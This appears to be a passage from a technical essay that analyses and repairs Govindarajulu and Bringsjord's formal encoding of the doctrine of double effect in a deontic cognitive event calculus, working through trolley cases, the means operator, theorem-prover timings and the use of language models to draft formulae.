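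They do not publish the totals, so the results below come from applying the repaired formula to their data. The trolley starts at position 0 of the main track at time 0 and moves one position per step. P1 stands at position 4 and P2 at position 5. In the switch case, P3 stands at position 3 of the side track, and the trolley switches from position 3 of the main track to position 0 of the side track. In the footbridge case, the agent pushes P3 onto position 3 of the main track before the trolley gets there. In both cases, changing tracks is assumed to take no time, and a person counts as dead from the step at which the trolley reaches them.

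If nobody acts, P1 is dead from time 4 and P2 from time 5. By time H, that makes H − 3 steps for P1 and H − 4 for P2, or 2H − 7 in all. After the switch, the trolley needs three steps to reach the junction and three more to reach P3, who is dead from time 6, for H − 5 steps. After the push, he is dead from time 3, for H − 2 steps. For any H of at least 6, the net benefits are:

```
Switch:  (2H − 7) − (H − 5)  =  H − 2
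Push:    (2H − 7) − (H − 2)  =  H − 5
```

The same expressions hold at H = 5, when the trolley has not yet reached P3 on the side track.

| Horizon H | Deaths prevented (steps) | Cost of switch | Net for switch | Cost of push | Net for push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 5 |

With γ at 0.5, the switch passes F2 at every horizon in the table. The push fails at H = 5 and passes from H = 6 onwards. If death began one step after impact, every net total from H = 6 onwards would fall by one and the push would first pass at H = 7. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that their two scenarios differ only in whether they satisfy F4, so the push must have passed F2 in their runs, which requires a horizon of at least 6 on the assumptions above.

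The push always scores three less than the switch, because P3 dies three steps earlier. The two acts would score the same on a simple count of deaths, since each saves two people and kills one. F2 instead measures how long people are dead before the horizon, which can give odd results. Suppose that only P1 is on the main track. Diverting the trolley from P1 to P3 exchanges one life for another, but the net benefit is (H − 3) − (H − 5) = 2, because P3 dies two steps later than P1 would have. The exchange satisfies F2, although two extra steps of life would hardly be a grave enough reason for causing a death in the traditional doctrine.

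Raising γ to 2 would block this exchange, but when an act saves more people than it kills, the total grows with every step and will exceed any threshold if the horizon is long enough. Even if γ were 50, the switch would pass once H reaches 53 and the push once H reaches 56. A value of γ therefore means little unless the modeller also fixes H.

One solution is to count deaths only at the horizon. The utility function already takes time as an argument, so μ(dead(P), y) can be −1 when y = H and 0 at every earlier time. If H is at least 6, the switch and the push each score 1, and the one-for-one exchange scores 0 and fails.

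Even with that change, γ is an absolute amount, whereas Mangan's condition concerns proportion. Killing 1,000 people to save 1,001 would score the same as killing one to save two.

Even in its repaired form, F2 also compares the act only with inaction. Suppose the bystander could send the trolley down a third, empty track. Diverting it towards P3 would still satisfy F2 and violate none of the other formulae. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s refinement about avoidable harm forbids this diversion. Among the 2017 clauses, C5 comes closest to forbidding it, since Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say the clause requires the act to be unavoidable.

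### F3: what the agent intends

F3a requires a good intention. For some time y after the act and no later than H, one of these must be true:

```
Γ ⊢ ∃f ∈ α_I  I(a, t, Holds(f, y))       with μ(f, y) > 0
Γ ⊢ ∃f ∈ α_T  I(a, t, ¬Holds(f, y))      with μ(f, y) < 0
```

In words, the agent intends to bring about a good fluent that the act starts, or intends to be rid of a bad fluent that the act ends. (The preprint joins the two options with "or" in a single formula.)

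F3b excludes bad intentions. For every such time y, both of these must be true:

```
Γ ⊬ I(a, t, Holds(f, y))       for each f ∈ α_I with μ(f, y) < 0
Γ ⊬ I(a, t, ¬Holds(f, y))      for each f ∈ α_T with μ(f, y) > 0
```

The doctor who injects morphine to relieve pain meets both conditions. The doctor who injects it to bring on death fails F3b, because Γ contains her intention that *failing* hold. If she also intends to relieve the pain, she meets F3a but still fails F3b.

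C3a requires the agent to intend *only* good effects, but F3a requires the agent to intend *at least one*. The English clause is the one that should be corrected. A bystander at the switch intends the trolley to be on the side track, since that is how he plans to save P1 and P2. The fluent for the trolley's being on that track has zero utility, so the effect is neutral rather than good. Taken strictly, "only" would forbid him to intend it, and the standard permitted case would fail the condition.

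"Only" is also too weak, because someone who leans on the switch by accident intends no effects and so satisfies the condition trivially. F3a excludes that case, in keeping with the traditional requirement that the agent intend the good effect. "Only" also makes C3b redundant, because an agent who intends only good effects intends no bad ones.

Bringsjord and colleagues kept "only" in their 2021 restatement. According to the survey *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022), a 2019 formulation by Lindner and colleagues uses the weaker wording, which requires the agent to intend some positive consequence, as F3a does.

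F3a also includes a remark in brackets, missing from the formula, that F2 should still hold when all other good effects are removed. This is meant to ensure that the intended benefit justifies the harm. For example, a bystander might throw the switch to win a small bet, foreseeing that P1 and P2 will live but not caring. He intends a good effect, winning money, and no harm, and the net benefit is large, so he satisfies F2 and both formulae in F3. He fails only if the remark becomes part of the condition, since his winnings cannot outweigh P3's death.

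Suppose diverting a trolley would save five people and kill two, and the agent intends all five rescues. If the remark's "all other good effects" means every good effect except one chosen rescue, the act can fail, because saving one person does not normally outweigh killing two. A better rule would remove only the good effects that the agent does not intend, then apply F2 to the remaining effects.

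F3a has the same problem with prevented deaths as F2. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's simulations, the agent's duty to save P1 and P2 produces an intention that neither ever be dead. But F3a checks for an intention about a fluent that the act ends, and throwing the switch ends nobody's death. Comparing two histories also helps here, if α_T includes the bad fluents that would have held without the act.

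The proof still needs a step from the derived intention, which concerns both people at all times, to F3a, which concerns one fluent at one time. The rules in the paper's appendix let agents extend their knowledge and beliefs by proof but include no such rule for intentions. A general rule of that kind would ruin the doctrine, because it would make every foreseen side effect of a plan an intended one. For example, from the intention that the trolley be on the side track and the facts in Γ about where P3 is standing, it would derive an intention that P3 be dead. A narrower rule would be enough, one that adds to an agent's intentions only what follows from them by logic alone, without facts about trolleys and tracks. The intention that P1 never be dead would then include the intention that P1 not be dead at time 4, but the intention about the track would imply no intention about P3.

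F3a requires a proof of a good intention, while F3b requires only that there be no proof of a bad one. A system with no recorded intentions therefore fails F3a, but a system that records its good intentions and omits its bad ones passes both.

Showing that no proof exists is also hard. As Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point out, provability in first-order logic is undecidable, so no program can always determine whether a formula follows from Γ. If a theorem prover finds no proof of a harmful intention, there may be none, or the search may have stopped too soon.

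### F4: the harm is not a means

The last formula uses the means operator:

```
Γ ⊢ ¬▷( Holds(f_b, t₁), Holds(f_g, t₂) )
```

For every bad fluent f_b that holds at t₁ and every good fluent f_g that holds at t₂, where both times fall after the act and no later than H, Γ must prove that the harm is not a means to the benefit. The formula has four versions because the harm and the benefit can each consist in a fluent holding or not holding. The definition of the means operator depends on what Γ can still prove without the formulae that mention the people or things involved in the harm.

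F4 is as strict as F2 about missing information. If Γ cannot settle whether the harm is a means, the act fails.

### Stronger versions of the doctrine

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe several ways to make the doctrine more demanding, one of which is to add the missing formula for C5. The simplest is to lengthen the horizon. They claim that increasing H gives stronger versions, but this is true of only some of the conditions:

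| Condition | Effect of a longer horizon |
|---|---|
| F1 | None, since H does not appear in it |
| F2 | Can make the condition easier or harder to meet |
| F3a | Easier, because the intended benefit may come later |
| F3b | Harder, because there are more times at which the agent must not intend harm |
| F4 | Harder, because there are more pairs of harms and benefits to check |

A longer horizon can make F2 easier to meet, as with the push, which fails at H = 5 and passes at H = 6. It can also make F2 harder to meet when a harm arrives late. At H = 5, the switch seems to do no harm because P3 is still alive. The calculation could likewise omit the harm from a slow poison if the horizon came before the first symptoms. A designer therefore cannot assume that an act which complies at one horizon also complies at every shorter one.

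The horizon can be infinite, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord expect that careful formalisation would keep the model tractable. F2 would need particular care because the net benefit of the switch, H − 2, has no finite value when H is infinite. Counting deaths only at the horizon would also be impossible, since there would be no last moment. The modeller could instead let the utilities shrink over time so that the sum converges.

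Another way to strengthen the doctrine is to apply it to an agent's conduct as a whole. In place of a single act, the condition covers every type of act and every time:

```
∀α, t   DDE(Γ, σ, a, α, t, H)
```

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord present this as a test of whether an agent in a given situation will comply at all times. The formula is far stricter than that, because it covers acts that the agent never performs. Nobody standing beside P3 on the footbridge could satisfy it, since pushing him is a possible act and does not comply. It would also rule out harmless acts such as tying a shoelace, which fails F2 because it produces no net benefit above γ. A usable version would cover only acts that the agent performs and that have a bad effect.

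The most general version would add "for every situation σ" at the front. The DCEC used in the 2017 paper cannot express this, because it represents a situation by a formula, such as one for "the autonomous agent is driving", and cannot quantify over formulae. An inspector could still check a finite list of situations one at a time, but would miss any situation not on it.

A similar limit applies to what agents can know about one another's compliance. The DDE predicate is not part of the language of DCEC because its definition refers to what Γ can prove, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord warn that adding a provability predicate to the language requires care. An outside inspector can establish that an act complies, but the agent may not know it. DCEC also cannot yet express that one agent knows that another knows that a third agent's act complies, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord planned to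 add in a later dialect.

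## How the calculus decides that a harm is a means

F4 requires a proof that no harm is a means to a benefit, so it needs a definition of "means". Neither the event calculus nor DCEC had a way to express this relation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord wanted a definition that needs nothing beyond the description of the case, so they did not write axioms about means, which would have resembled the labelling rules in the ACORDA programs. Inspired by the philosopher John Pollock's work on subjunctive reasoning, they take away the people and things involved in the harm and check whether the benefit still occurs. The harm was a side effect if it does and a means if it doesn't.

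### Collecting names and deleting formulae

The procedure begins by collecting every name in the harmful fluent f, a set written ⊙(f). Names include constants such as *jack* and function expressions such as *sister(mary)*. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give two examples:

```
⊙(hungry(jack))                 =  {jack}
⊙(married(jack, sister(mary)))  =  {jack, sister(mary), mary}
```

The reasoner then deletes from Γ every formula that contains any of these names. The expression ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) stands for the formulae that remain. Finally, the reasoner asks whether this reduced theory proves that the good effect fails. If f holds at t₁ and the good fluent g holds at t₂ in the full theory, the definition as their prose describes it is:

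```
Γ ⊢ ▷(Holds(f, t₁), Holds(g, t₂))
      iff   t₂ > t₁   and   ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t₂)
```

In the trolley cases, the benefit is that somebody does not die. The test in the matching version of the definition is whether the reduced theory proves Holds(dead(P1), t₂).

Deleting formulae can yield a new conclusion, such as P1's death, only because proof in the event calculus is non-monotonic. Once the push is removed from the list of events, the reasoner concludes that nothing stopped the trolley.

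The formula in the preprint differs from the prose. Its final part is:

```
Γ − ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) ⊢ ¬Holds(g, t₂)
```

Since ⊗(Γ, ⊙(f)) is already the reduced theory, subtracting it from Γ leaves exactly the formulae that should be deleted according to the prose. In the footbridge case, the remaining formulae would include the push and P3 but no trolley, so P1 would be safe, P3's death would count as a side effect, and the push would satisfy F4. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord report that the push fails F4, so they presumably implemented the prose version. Removing "Γ −" corrects the formula.

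The definition is also incomplete, because it specifies when Γ proves that a harm is a means, whereas F4 requires a proof that the harm is *not* a means. The natural way to complete it is to require that the reduced theory still prove the good effect.

### The four trolley cases

In the footbridge case, the harm is dead(P3), and the only name in it is P3. Deleting the formulae that mention P3 removes both the man and the push, because the 2017 vocabulary represents the push as push(P3, track₁, 3). The trolley then runs along the main track and reaches P1 at time 4. P1's survival depended on the deleted formulae, so P3's death is a means.

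In the switch case, the act is switch(trolley, track₁, track₂), which doesn't mention P3, so it stays. Deletion removes only his position on the side track. General rules, such as the rule that anyone the trolley reaches will die, also stay because they use variables instead of names. The trolley still turns onto the side track and P1 and P2 still live, so P3's death is a side effect.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord simulated only these two cases. Applying the definition to the other two gives the last two rows of the table.

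| Case | Formulae that go with P3 | Where the trolley goes without them | P3's death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | His position | Down the empty side track | Side effect |
| Footbridge | The push | Along the main track to P1 and P2 | Means |
| Loop | His position and weight | Round the loop to P1 and P2 | Means |
| Man-in-front | His position | Into the heavy object, which slows it | Side effect |

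These are the verdicts that Thomson's vanishing test gives, which is unsurprising, since both tests remove the victim and look at what happens to the others. (Whether the loop verdict is right is a separate dispute.)

The loop verdict also depends on the horizon. Suppose the trolley would loop back to P2 at time 10 and P1 one step later if P3 were not there to stop it. At any horizon below 10, the reduced theory contains no death that P3's presence prevented. The diversion therefore satisfies F4 at H = 9 but fails it at H = 10.

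### Verdicts that depend on wording

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect" and discuss one difficulty with it. When somebody breaks a window by throwing a stone, the definition seems to work well, because deleting the stone leaves the window whole. But when somebody hits the window with a bat, the window is involved in both the blow and the breakage, so deletion removes the window along with the bat. They concede that this is unintuitive but maintain that the definition still works, because a window that isn't there doesn't break.

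The stone example has the same problem, since "throwing the stone at the window" also mentions the window. A small change to the bat example makes the verdict wrong as well as odd. If the bat only brushes against the window a moment before a stone from elsewhere smashes it, deleting the bat and the window still leaves no broken window, so the calculus counts the brush as a means to the breakage.

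One could fix this by deleting only the names that do not also appear in the benefit. This would delete the bat but keep the window, so the stone would still break the window, and the brush would correctly count as a side effect.

That repair does not help when the victim's name turns up elsewhere in the description. Consider a constructed variant of the switch case in which P3 happens to own the switch, and the modeller calls it *switch_of(P3)*:

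```
happens(action(I, throw(switch_of(P3))), 3)
```

This formula contains the name P3, so deleting P3 also deletes the throwing of the switch. The trolley then stays on the main track and kills P1 and P2, so P3's death counts as a means and the standard permitted act fails F4. If the modeller instead calls the switch s₁ and records its ownership in a separate formula, deletion removes only the fact about ownership, and the act passes even though the railway is the same.

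The push can also be excused if the modeller describes the harm as struck_by(P3, trolley) instead of dead(P3). The collected names then include the trolley, so deletion removes it. Nothing then threatens P1 or P2, and the harm to P3 counts as a side effect.

The result also depends on how Γ is divided into formulae, because deletion applies to whole formulae. A modeller can list the throwing of the switch and P3's position as two formulae, or join them with "and" as one. The two versions are logically equivalent, but in the joined version, deleting P3's position also deletes the throwing of the switch, and his death then counts as a means.

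Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's basic definition assumes that each thing has at most one name, so they supply a second definition for theories where this is false. It deletes any formula containing a term that Γ proves equal to one of the collected names. Formulas that refer to a victim by another name are therefore deleted too, but this doesn't help with the owned switch, because the term for the switch is not another name for P3. A modeller could avoid these errors by splitting every conjunction and giving each object a name of its own, but the definition doesn't include these rules, so they would have to be added to the method.

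### Harm and benefit in one patient

The doctrine's defenders often apply it to surgery, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several who treat the patient's possible death as a foreseen risk of a dangerous operation. Cases of this kind are difficult for the means operator because the harm and the benefit share a name. Take a constructed example in which an eye operation restores a patient's sight and leaves the eye sore:

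```
happens(operate(patient), 2)
initiates(operate(patient), sighted(patient), 2)
initiates(operate(patient), sore(patient), 2)
```

The soreness contributes nothing to the patient's sight. But the only name in sore(patient) is *patient*, which appears in all three formulae, and removing them leaves nothing that gives the patient sight. If the reasoner treats as false any fact that nobody has stated or brought about, it concludes that sighted(patient) does not hold. The soreness then counts as a means, so the operation fails F4.

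The result reverses if the modeller instead writes that the patient was blind and that the operation ends the blindness. Deletion then removes the patient's original blindness along with the operation. The reduced theory implies that the patient is not blind, so the benefit can still be derived and the calculus classifies the soreness as a side effect.

The repair that worked for the window fails here. The harm and the benefit contain the same names, so if shared names are kept, there is nothing to delete. No harm to the patient could then count as a means to the patient's own good. That result is right for the sore eye but wrong for an amputation that saves a patient's life, because losing the limb is how the patient survives.

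The morphine case from the event-calculus trace has the same weakness. Its harmful fluent was *failing*, which contains no name, so the set of collected names is empty and deletion removes nothing. The harm can therefore never count as a means, even for the doctor who injects to end the patient's suffering by ending his life. If the modeller writes failing(patient) and relieved(patient) instead, deletion removes the formula that links the injection to the relief, and the doctor who wants only to relieve pain fails F4.

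### Does a means have to come first?

The definition requires the benefit to hold later than the harm. This fits ordinary means, such as stopping a trolley before it reaches P1, but it conflicts with the *New Catholic Encyclopedia*'s refinement that only the order of causes matters.

The requirement that the harm come before the benefit excludes fewer cases than it seems to, because fluents persist. F4 compares every moment at which a harm holds with every moment at which a benefit holds. Long after P3 dies, for example, he is still dead and P1 is still alive. There is therefore a pair of moments with the harm first unless the benefit has ended by the time the harm begins.

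In a constructed example, kidnappers will do an agent a favour as soon as an unstoppable bomb is set to kill their enemy tomorrow. The agent sets it. If the favour is to free a hostage for good, the hostage is still free after the enemy dies, and deleting the enemy from Γ removes the bargain, so his death counts as a means. If the favour is one phone call today, the call ends before he dies. No pair has the harm before the benefit, so F4 does not count his death as a means. The agent trades a man's life for a favour in both cases, and the verdict differs only because the phone call is brief.

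### The problem of closeness

The person who pushes P3 off the footbridge needs P3's body in front of the trolley but does not need P3 to die. If P3 stopped the trolley and walked away unhurt, the plan would still have succeeded. Under the strict definition of intention, the pusher therefore seems to intend the impact and merely foresee the death, so the doctrine no longer forbids the act it is best known for forbidding.

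Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Chyrowicz (2023), in *Niebezpieczne związki*, traces it to Foot's 1967 article, where the cave explorers claim that they want only to blow the stuck man into small pieces, not to kill him. Galvão (2021), in *Doutrina do Duplo Efeito*, describes it as a challenge to explain the very distinction between intention and mere foresight.

Jonathan Bennett pressed the objection in his 1980 Tanner Lectures, using the pair of bombers. The terror bomber wants to demoralise the enemy, which only requires the civilians to seem dead until the war is over. His plan would still work if they came back to life afterwards. Bennett concluded that their actual deaths are no more part of his plan than the deaths near the munitions factory are part of the tactical bomber's.

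Similar reasoning can excuse almost any killing. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, imagines someone whose only defence against a lethal attacker is a flame-thrower fired at close range. Followers of Aquinas would accept that the defender may intend only to incapacitate the attacker, while knowing that the flames will kill him. McMahan warns that if intended means are defined this narrowly, the doctrine becomes "limitlessly permissive".

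Foot doubted that anyone could draw the line. She instead explained her cases by saying that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to help them.

Warren Quinn revised the doctrine to distinguish direct from indirect agency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. An agent harms someone directly when he deliberately involves them in something to further his purpose through their involvement, and the harm results at least partly from that involvement. The harm itself need not be useful. The pusher clearly involves P3 in this way, whether or not he also intends P3's death. Quinn permits direct harm, but requires a greater benefit to offset it than he does for indirect harm. In the 2017 conditions, this would mean replacing F4's flat prohibition with a higher threshold γ.

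FitzPatrick (2006), in *The Intend/Foresee Distinction and the Problem of "Closeness"*, defends the original line by explaining what closeness is. He separates harms that an intended state of affairs causes from harms that it constitutes. A man's being in small pieces constitutes his death rather than causing it, so the explorers cannot intend the first and only foresee the second. The footbridge case is less clear on this account because the impact seems to cause the death, although being crushed is surely a serious harm in itself.

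None of these proposals is generally accepted, and a formal test for means has to take a position on the question. The 2016 counterfactual test sets the harm to false and leaves everything else in place. If the modeller treats P3's death as the harm and his body as what stops the trolley, preventing only the death leaves the trolley stopped, so the test permits the push. Berreby and colleagues avoid this result because in their model a single event, the crash, both kills the man and stops the trolley.

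### Testing for presence instead of harm

The means operator forbids the push without determining whether the pusher needs P3's death or only his body. The harm affects the calculation only through the times at which it holds and the names it contains. The fluents dead(P3), bruised(P3) and frightened(P3) contain the same name, so deletion removes the same formulae for each. If all three hold at the same time, they receive the same verdict. The operator therefore tests whether the rescue needed P3 to be there, not what his death contributed to it.

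A plan can require a person's help without requiring the harm that person suffers. For example, the agent might ask P3, a signalman, to throw the switch, knowing that a fault in the lever will electrocute him. The rescue needs P3 to throw the switch, but his death does nothing to help it, so his death is a side effect under the third traditional condition. The operator nevertheless classifies his death as a means, because deleting P3 leaves nobody to throw the switch.

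The opposite error, treating a means as a side effect, is more serious. In Foot's cave, the explorers use dynamite to kill the stuck man because he is in their way. Deleting him from Γ also unblocks the exit, so the others walk out before the water rises. Because the benefit remains, his death counts as a side effect and F4 permits the dynamite.

The same thing happens whenever the victim is the obstacle or the threat. In a traditional pair of cases listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia, a person may not kill somebody who is plotting against him but may strike a fatal blow in self-defence against an attacker. F4 passes both, since deleting the plotter removes the plot and deleting the attacker removes the attack. It also fails to separate an abortion to save a woman's life from a hysterectomy on a pregnant woman with cancer, although the traditional doctrine treats the fetus's death as a side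 effect only in the second case.

A defender can reply that the definition was only meant as a first attempt. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord claim only that it is good enough to simulate scenarios that psychologists have used to test whether people follow the doctrine. It is good enough for the switch and footbridge cases if they are described carefully.

A more ambitious defence would adopt Quinn's view. If the wrong lies in using a person, it is right to test whether the plan needed that person, and the test gives the correct verdict on the signalman, because the agent furthers the rescue by involving him. This defence does not extend to the cave, because Quinn also counts removing a person who is an obstacle as direct agency, though he finds it less objectionable than exploiting someone's presence. The explorers deliberately blow the man out of the exit, and deletion cannot show this because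 it compares their act with a world in which he was never there.

The defender could leave such cases to F3b, the condition against bad intentions. If the modeller assigns negative utility to being blown to pieces and being hit by a trolley, as well as to death, the explorers and the pusher both intend a bad effect and fail F3b. Alternatively, Γ could include a rule based on FitzPatrick's distinction, so that an agent who intends a state of affairs also intends any harm that it constitutes. Either method at least lets an inspector read the judgement about closeness and object to it. The explorers might still claim that they intended only a clear exit, so Γ would also have to record how they planned to clear it.

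## Checking trolley plans by proof

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord tested their conditions on the switch and footbridge cases in two stages. They first simulated each case in the event calculus, once with the act and once without it, to find where the trolley goes and who dies. They then checked the conditions themselves, using ShadowProver, a theorem prover for DCEC, for those on prohibition and intention. The modeller supplied a good deal of what the test needed:

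| Item | Source |
|---|---|
| The tracks, the starting positions, and the effects of switching and pushing | The modeller |
| The utilities and the threshold γ | The modeller |
| The duty to save P1 and P2, and the agent's belief that it has this duty | The modeller |
| The trolley's position at each time, and who dies when | Event-calculus simulation |
| The agent's intention to save P1 and P2 | A modal rule applied to the duty |
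| Whether the act meets F1, F3 and F4 | A proof, or a failure to find one |

The main axiom about motion makes the trolley's position on a track equal to the time since it entered that track. So if nobody acts, the trolley is at position 23 of the main track at time 23.

The published times are short:

| Case | Formulae in Γ | Simulation without the act | Simulation with the act | Check of F4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
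| Switch | 39 | 0.591 s | 1.116 s | 0.49 s |
| Footbridge | 38 | 0.602 s | 0.801 s | 0.055 s |

Checking F1 and both parts of F3 took another 0.57 seconds for the two cases together. The total is about 4.2 seconds, almost three quarters of it for simulation. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give no separate time for F2. Checking F4 took about nine times as long for the switch as for the push. They don't explain the gap, but approving an act requires checking every pair of harm and benefit, while one pair that violates F4 is enough to reject it.

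Govindarajulu and Bringsjord later called this a "stopwatch" test in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic* (2017), which is a fair description. The times show that the check is feasible for a theory of about forty formulae, but they don't show how it would scale to the theory a self-driving car would need.

### From a duty to an intention

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord used the duty to save P1 and P2 to derive the intention that F3a needs, rather than writing that intention into Γ directly. They would have preferred the agent to work out the duty from more basic premises, but they note that experimenters also tell human subjects outright to save the people on the track.

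Let χ stand for the statement that neither P1 nor P2 is ever dead:

```
χ  =  ¬∃t Holds(dead(P1), t)  ∧  ¬∃t Holds(dead(P2), t)
```

With a for the agent and σ for the trolley situation, the derivation runs:

```
1.  K(a, now, σ)                    given
2.  B(a, now, O(a, now, σ, χ))      given
3.  O(a, now, σ, χ)                 given
4.  B(a, now, σ)                    from 1: knowledge implies belief
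5.  K(a, now, I(a, now, χ))         from 2, 3 and 4: the obligation rule
6.  I(a, now, χ)                    from 5: knowledge implies truth
```

Line 5 uses the obligation rule as Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state it in the later paper, where the agent also knows that it has the intention.

The duty in line 3 does not fit the printed grammar of DCEC, which allows duties only about actions. The later paper keeps this restriction. The printed χ also has a misplaced bracket, which puts the time inside *dead* instead of *Holds*.

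Rewriting the duty as an action would satisfy the grammar but defeat the purpose of the test, because a duty in Γ to throw the switch would already settle whether the agent may throw it. F3a would also fail, because the derived intention would be about the switch rather than anyone's survival.

The better fix is to widen the grammar. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) describes a small fragment of DCEC in which a duty can be any formula, including χ.

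A wider grammar would cause a problem when combined with another rule in *Counterfactual Conditionals*, under which an agent who intends something perceives it to be true at later times. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that this rule leaves out agents who fail to carry out their intentions. In DCEC, perception implies knowledge and knowledge implies truth, so if an agent intended P1 to stay alive, it would follow that P1 stays alive. But the event calculus proves that P1 dies at time 4 if nobody acts, so the theory would contradict itself. The original 2017 paper avoids this problem because its version of the rule applies only to intended actions.

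The obligation rule also requires that the agent actually has the duty, as line 3 states. Suppose a bystander accepts the duty to save P1 and P2 but also falsely believes that he ought to kill P3. He has no duty to kill P3, so the rule yields no intention to kill, and he passes F3b unless the modeller records that intention separately.

The corresponding rule in the 2019 fragment needs only the agent's beliefs about the situation and the duty. Under that rule, P3's death would be one of this bystander's goals, which seems closer to the truth about him. The fragment has an operator for goals but none for intentions, so F3b would have to refer to goals to exclude him.

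### Both acts pass the intention conditions

The doctrine is best known for its distinction between intending and foreseeing, yet the switch and the push both satisfied F3.

This happens because the only source of intentions in Γ is the duty to save P1 and P2, which is the same in both cases and does not mention P3. The derived intention doesn't depend on what the agent does, so no act could fail F3b in this theory. An agent who shot P3 for no reason would also pass F3b, although he would fail other conditions. The result also matters for the doctrine of triple effect, which permits some acts that F4 forbids and relies on intention to exclude the rest.

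DCEC also lacks a rule that derives an intended means from an intended end, as Foot's definition would require. A modeller could add one:

```
I(a, t, G)  ∧  happens(action(a, α), t)  ∧  ▷(F, G)  →  I(a, t, F)
```

Here F is an effect of α. The rule implies that an agent who intends G also intends F if the agent's act produces F as a means to G. The push would then fail F3b, and the switch would still pass.

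But F3b would now depend on the means operator and share its mistakes. In the case of the signalman and the faulty lever, the agent would count as intending to electrocute the signalman under the new rule.

F3b can separate two agents if Γ contains different intentions for them, as it does for the two doctors with the morphine. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did not simulate such a pair, so although their runs show F4 rejecting an act that it should reject, they include no comparable test of F3b.

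### Searching for a proof that should not exist

ShadowProver alternates between ordinary first-order search and modal rules. According to *ShadowProver*, a web page from the Rensselaer laboratory behind the program (RAIR Lab), it first replaces every modal formula, such as K(a, t, Killer(Moe)), with a plain letter called its shadow. It then passes the resulting first-order problem to an existing prover, SNARK. If SNARK finds no proof, the program uses the modal rules to add premises and starts again. In the murder mystery, "a knows that the knife's owner is the killer" and "a knows that Moe is the killer" become different letters, so SNARK cannot derive one from the other using the fact that Moe owns the knife. In the trolley cases, the obligation rule adds the intention to save P1 and P2 as a premise between searches. According to Govindarajulu and colleagues, writing all the rules of DCEC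 in first-order logic would also be accurate but can be slow.

A successful search produces a proof that someone else can check line by line. The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions in Γ, but not that Γ describes the railway or the agent correctly.

F2, F3a and F4 require proofs of this kind. F3b requires that no such proof exist, and so does F1 unless it is repaired to require a proof of permission. A systematic search will eventually find a first-order proof if one exists, but may run forever if none does.

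The 2019 algorithm returns "fail" when the first-order prover has failed and the modal rules can add no new formulas. The sketch of the algorithm assumes a first-order prover that always reports failure when no proof exists. No such prover is possible because first-order logic is undecidable, so a real prover has to give up at some point. The modal rules may also keep adding formulas forever, because beliefs carry forward in time and each later moment yields another one.

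Govindarajulu and colleagues leave it to future work to prove that their algorithm is *sound*, meaning that it proves only what follows, and *complete*, meaning that it finds a proof whenever one exists. If it is incomplete, it may miss a proof even when its search ends on its own. A second program, such as *Eminence Prover*, which is also designed for a dialect of DCEC, could help catch invalid proofs. But a proof may still exist even if both programs fail to find one.

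Stopping a search too early therefore affects the conditions differently:

| Condition | What the prover must establish | Result if the search stops too early |
|---|---|---|
| F1, inner negation deleted | No proof of a prohibition | Passes |
| F1, proof of permission required | A proof that the act is not forbidden | Fails |
| F2 | A proof that the net benefit exceeds γ | Fails |
| F3a | A proof of a good intention | Fails |
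| F3b | No proof of a bad intention | Passes |
| F4 | A proof that the harm is not a means | Fails |

Stopping the proof search early makes the test too strict for F2, F3a and F4, which is the safer error, but too lenient for F3b. An inspector who stops every search after one second will approve at least as many agents on F3b as one who waits an hour.

Undecidability need not be an obstacle in the trolley cases, which involve three people, two tracks and, with a finite horizon, a limited number of moments. A program could replace each general rule about the railway with its instances and solve the resulting finite problem. Some dialects of the calculus also limit how deeply modal operators can be nested, which would help to keep the modal part finite. A machine operating in a city would have to deal with a larger domain.

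In ordinary first-order logic, one can also show that a formula doesn't follow by describing a situation in which all the premises are true and the formula is false. Programs called model finders search for such situations. This method could work for F3b if there were an agreed account of what makes "a intends φ" true or false in a situation. DCEC doesn't provide one because it explicitly rejects model-based reasoning.

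Even an unlimited search cannot find an intention that the modeller left out of Γ. For example, if Γ records only the duty to save P1 and P2, a bystander who throws the switch to kill an enemy passes F3b.

A stricter F3b could require a proof that the agent does *not* intend the harm:

```
Γ ⊢ ¬I(a, t, Holds(f, y))       for each f ∈ α_I with μ(f, y) < 0
```

A matching formula would cover good fluents that the act ends. With this version, missing information in Γ would no longer count in the agent's favour. But a bystander who only wants to save P1 and P2 would also fail, because the obligation rule produces only positive intentions.

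The modeller could add an assumption that the agent has only the intentions that follow from Γ, much as the event calculus assumes that only the listed events happen. This is harmless for a character in a thought experiment, whose intentions are defined by the story. But an inspector of a real machine wants to find out whether it has other intentions, and the assumption would rule them out without checking.

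### Language models as translators

Someone had to write the 39 formulae for the switch case, but language models can now draft formulae from ordinary text, which might remove much of that work. In *Identifying & Rectifying Defective and Deceptive “Reasoning” from LLMs*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2023) proposed combining the two technologies differently, by using a platform that includes DCEC to check the reasoning of language models.

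In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) built a pipeline that turns written moral arguments into formal proofs. Each case has premises, a conclusion and an explanation of how the premises lead to the conclusion. A language model translates all three into logic. The software checks that the formulae are well formed and that the premises and explanation don't contradict each other. The theorem prover Isabelle/HOL then tries to derive the conclusion. If the proof fails, the language model receives the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times.

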